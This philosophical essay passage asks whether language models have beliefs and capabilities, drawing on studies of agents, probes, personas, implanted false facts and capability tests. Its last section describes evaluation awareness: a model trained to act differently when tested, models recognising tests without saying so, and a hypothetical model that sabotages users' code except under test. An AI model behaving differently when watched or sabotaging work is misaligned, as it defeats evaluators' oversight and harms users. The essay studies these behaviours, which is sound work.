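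Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a group of agents that other researchers built to live in Smallville, a simulated town. The software describes an agent's surroundings in words, records its observations in a file and gives the important entries to a language model, which plans what the agent will do next. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that all viable narrow accounts imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's account, agents that can't have experiences would be borderline believers at most.

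The conclusion about narrow accounts is plausible because the software largely determines which prompts count. The goal is in the agent's file and is given to the model when the agent makes plans, so we don't need to ask what would happen under some unrelated prompt. But then the agent, not the model, wants to hold a party, because the same weights would produce another agent's plans if the software gave them that agent's file.

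In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models represent the world, but find the evidence inconclusive about whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They are impressed by coding agents, which break a goal into steps, test their code and try again when a plan fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and has beliefs about what is wrong with it. But its goal comes from the user, it starts each session with no memory of the last, and training may have given it only shallow tendencies that change with the prompt.

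Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a slight change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a different agent, so someone who asks for a poem one day and a game of chess the next has dealt with two agents, and only the second wants to win at chess. The other is that the model produces all its outputs in pursuit of a single goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, a model that contradicts itself may have stable beliefs and be lying about them.

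Under the first reply, only the prompts within one conversation count. The second reply allows all prompts to count, but it is hard to test because almost any answer might please somebody. To show that a model is lying, we need another way to find out what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions, and reports that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. This method assumes that the model is more honest when it answers those questions than when we suspect it of lying. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is still a rule for choosing which prompts reveal the model's beliefs.

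Goldstein and Levinstein expect that looking inside models will help us find out what they believe, since researchers can inspect everything in them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that we would still have to observe behaviour in many contexts. Researchers often use a probe, a small program that learns to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Even if the probe works, the model may accept the true sentences without believing them, as a lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, so we have to vary the stakes and see what the model does to tell acceptance from belief.

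This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but it doesn't show how much variation is compatible with having a belief. People also hesitate to act on their beliefs when a mistake would have very bad consequences.

### Weights, conversations and characters

If each session produces a different agent, the beliefs don't belong to the weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for what has the beliefs. Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may move from a computer in New York to one in Texas, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

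Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest of the existing candidates is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. Jonathan Birch objected that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that for each new token (a word or part of one), the model also draws on stored results from processing all the earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, that gives 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections after the first hundred tokens. Earlier processing is therefore among the causes of what the model says next. Birch could still answer that the stored results add no new information, since anyone with the weights and the transcript could recompute them.

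Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views on which the subject is a persona, a character that the model adopts. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and that training a model to write insecure code can give it a broadly "evil" character, which then appears in unrelated conversations. So a character can be a fairly stable set of dispositions, even if the weights can produce many of them.

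*EigenBench* (2025) roughly measures how much the values a system expresses depend on its persona and how much on the underlying model. It combined five models with five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a neutral one, and scored the values that all 25 combinations expressed. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the model explained the other 21%. These figures depend on which personas the researchers chose. If the five had been nearly alike, the persona would have explained very little.

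The setting also depends on what we take the subject to be. If the subject is the weights, every prompt is part of the setting. If it is a virtual instance, the conversation so far is part of the subject, and the setting includes only what someone might say next. That leaves fewer prompts to consider, but we still have to decide which of them count.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

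*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to different prompts. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each model answered 16 questions about each case, of which three asked how likely something was and thirteen asked for a decision.

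Most of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. For example, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 20%. Another told it that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that won 4 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. If the probability is *p*, the bet is worth on average

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

points, so it is worth taking if *p* is above 0.2. A model with a degree of belief of 0.3 should therefore act in all three cases. It should refuse if the prize is only 2 points, since the bet is then worth 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1.

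Smolin and Wilder inferred the degree of belief, *z*, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where β is positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. For the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable and were often more reluctant to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

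This is good evidence that the idea of belief helps predict what the strongest models do, at least under prompts like these. Smolin and Wilder chose plain questions about single decisions, and a rational person would rely on the same degree of belief in all of them. If they had assigned the models different characters or argued with their answers, a single degree of belief might have predicted much less. Weaker models might have looked more consistent if every decision had been a bet.

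They also tested whether a belief belongs to the weights or to the conversation. Two models reasoned about the same case five separate times and gave several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. So a model seems to start different conversations with similar beliefs, which come from its weights and change as it reasons.

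### Teaching a model something false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments in its tests of how deeply models believe false facts that researchers implant in them. It counts a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents what it learned in ordinary training.

They chose 24 false facts, from believable ones about recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They implanted most of them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing particular weights, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. To test whether the model believed that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the correct 350°F, for instance, they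 asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just learned something false, and had another model argue with it for four turns.

Editing the weights worked badly throughout. A model with the fact in its prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. A model trained on the documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. So if Slocum and colleagues had tested only related tasks, they would have concluded that stating a fact in the prompt was enough to make a model believe it.

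The model trained on the inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but identified it as false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it. As with Ellen's belief about Spanish nouns, once we have described how the model responds to each kind of prompt, there may be nothing more to find out about whether it believes the law.

Counting challenges as tests of belief also raises a problem about finks. A juror who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may well have believed until then that the defendant was guilty. The argument is like a reverse fink, because it removes the belief just when we test for it. A debate adds to the conversation without changing the model's weights, so if the believer is the virtual instance, it may have had the belief at the start of the debate and lost it by the end. Giving way in a debate therefore doesn't show that a model never believed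 the fact. Slocum and colleagues still have a good reason to include debates, since they want to know whether implanted facts behave like ordinary knowledge.

The researchers also used probes to look inside the models. One kind of probe usually classified the implanted facts as true, except for the most absurd. A stricter probe classified most of the implanted facts as false, but it missed the most believable ones. The researchers note that a model might represent an implanted fact differently for reasons other than disbelief, such as the unusual style of the invented documents.

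Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact put in a marked place in its prompt. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in that place each time, and then tested it on new ones. On simple questions, it seemed to believe the new facts 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, its beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on a single fact.

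Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. This mattered a lot because when the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. The reason for the rule was that a model that writes "the provided facts state" may only be following an instruction. But a person who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" usually believes it. If models could cite their sources, the original model would seem to believe more.

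They then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The rate rose again, but they warn that the rate had become harder to trust because they had trained the model to score well on it. They also looked for signs of words like "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity, and found no more for false facts in the marked place than for true ones.

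All of these tests left the fact in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model to give its original answers when the marked place was empty. The weights therefore dispose the model to act on whichever new fact is there, without favouring any of them. The model may believe a fact when that fact is in its prompt, but the weights alone don't give it that belief.

### What a model is able to do

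We can say that a model has a capability on much weaker evidence. If it adds correctly only when the prompt tells it to work step by step, we still say it can add. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes an "orthodox analysis" on which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. These conditions include how the prompt phrases the question.

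*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average success over a range of questions and prompts, much like the proportion account of dispositions. Suppose a model always succeeds with one of twenty equally weighted prompts and always fails with the others. It has the capability by the orthodox analysis, but its average success is 5%.

Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox analysis counts successes that are coincidental. If we tell a model to answer 57 to every question and then ask for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer without adding. In a real example, BERT, an earlier language model, did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on simple rules, such as checking how many words the sentences shared, and it did worse when researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

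So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. In slightly different words, their account is:

*A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which this reliably holds: if its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then it succeeds in doing X.*

The added condition is similar to trying, though Harding and Sharadin don't claim that models really try. To check whether an output is directed at adding, we can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and replace "+" with "plus", which shouldn't. The model that we told to answer 57 fails the first check, so its correct answer doesn't count as an attempt to add. A model that hardly ever tries will also hardly ever try and fail, so they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

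We can't define belief by what a model would do in *some* circumstances, even with their extra condition. With the right prompt, a model could argue consistently that the Earth is flat, adapting to each new objection and ignoring irrelevant changes of wording. This would show that it can play a flat-earther, not that it believes the Earth is flat.

Some conditions mask a capability by stopping it from showing. For example, companies often add a filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs before users see them. Harding and Sharadin say that a perfect filter would mask the model's general capability, but that the model as deployed would lack it. They suggest counting something as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. By that rule, it would make sense to count the filter as part of the model if nobody ever tested the model without it.

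### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints to its code in tests but not in ordinary use. Type hints are notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more like that of a model in ordinary use, it added fewer hints.

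Such recognition can be hard to detect from outside. The same paper reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Whether recognising a test is a fink, a mask or part of the disposition depends on which disposition we mean. The model that adds type hints is disposed to add them when it recognises a test, so recognition is part of the trigger. But suppose a model would sabotage its users' code whenever it could, except when it recognised a test. If we ask whether it is disposed to sabotage code, recognition seems to be a mask, because it stops the sabotage during the test but leaves the weights unchanged, so the sabotage can resume in ordinary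 use. This obstacle is inside the model, but it is temporary, so even Handfield and Bird could allow that the disposition remains.

Recognising a test would be a fink only if it removed the disposition being tested. That can't happen to a disposition of the weights, because the weights don't change during a test. It might happen to a disposition of a virtual instance, if recognising the test early in a conversation changed what the instance was disposed to do for the rest of the conversation. And if the model has a goal of passing tests, we should expect that goal to make it behave well in them.

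We could try to remove the mask by altering the model's internal activity, as the researchers did with the type hints, but this may do more than stop the model recognising the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that partly distinguish tests from ordinary use in six models. When they strengthened or weakened such a signal too much, one model returned empty responses. An altered model's behaviour may tell us little about the original, as with the woman whose brain we imagined enlarging. It is safer to leave the model unaltered and use prompts that it doesn't recognise as tests. But such prompts are hard to identify, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts in Heidari and colleagues' experiments gave no sign that it had recognised a test.
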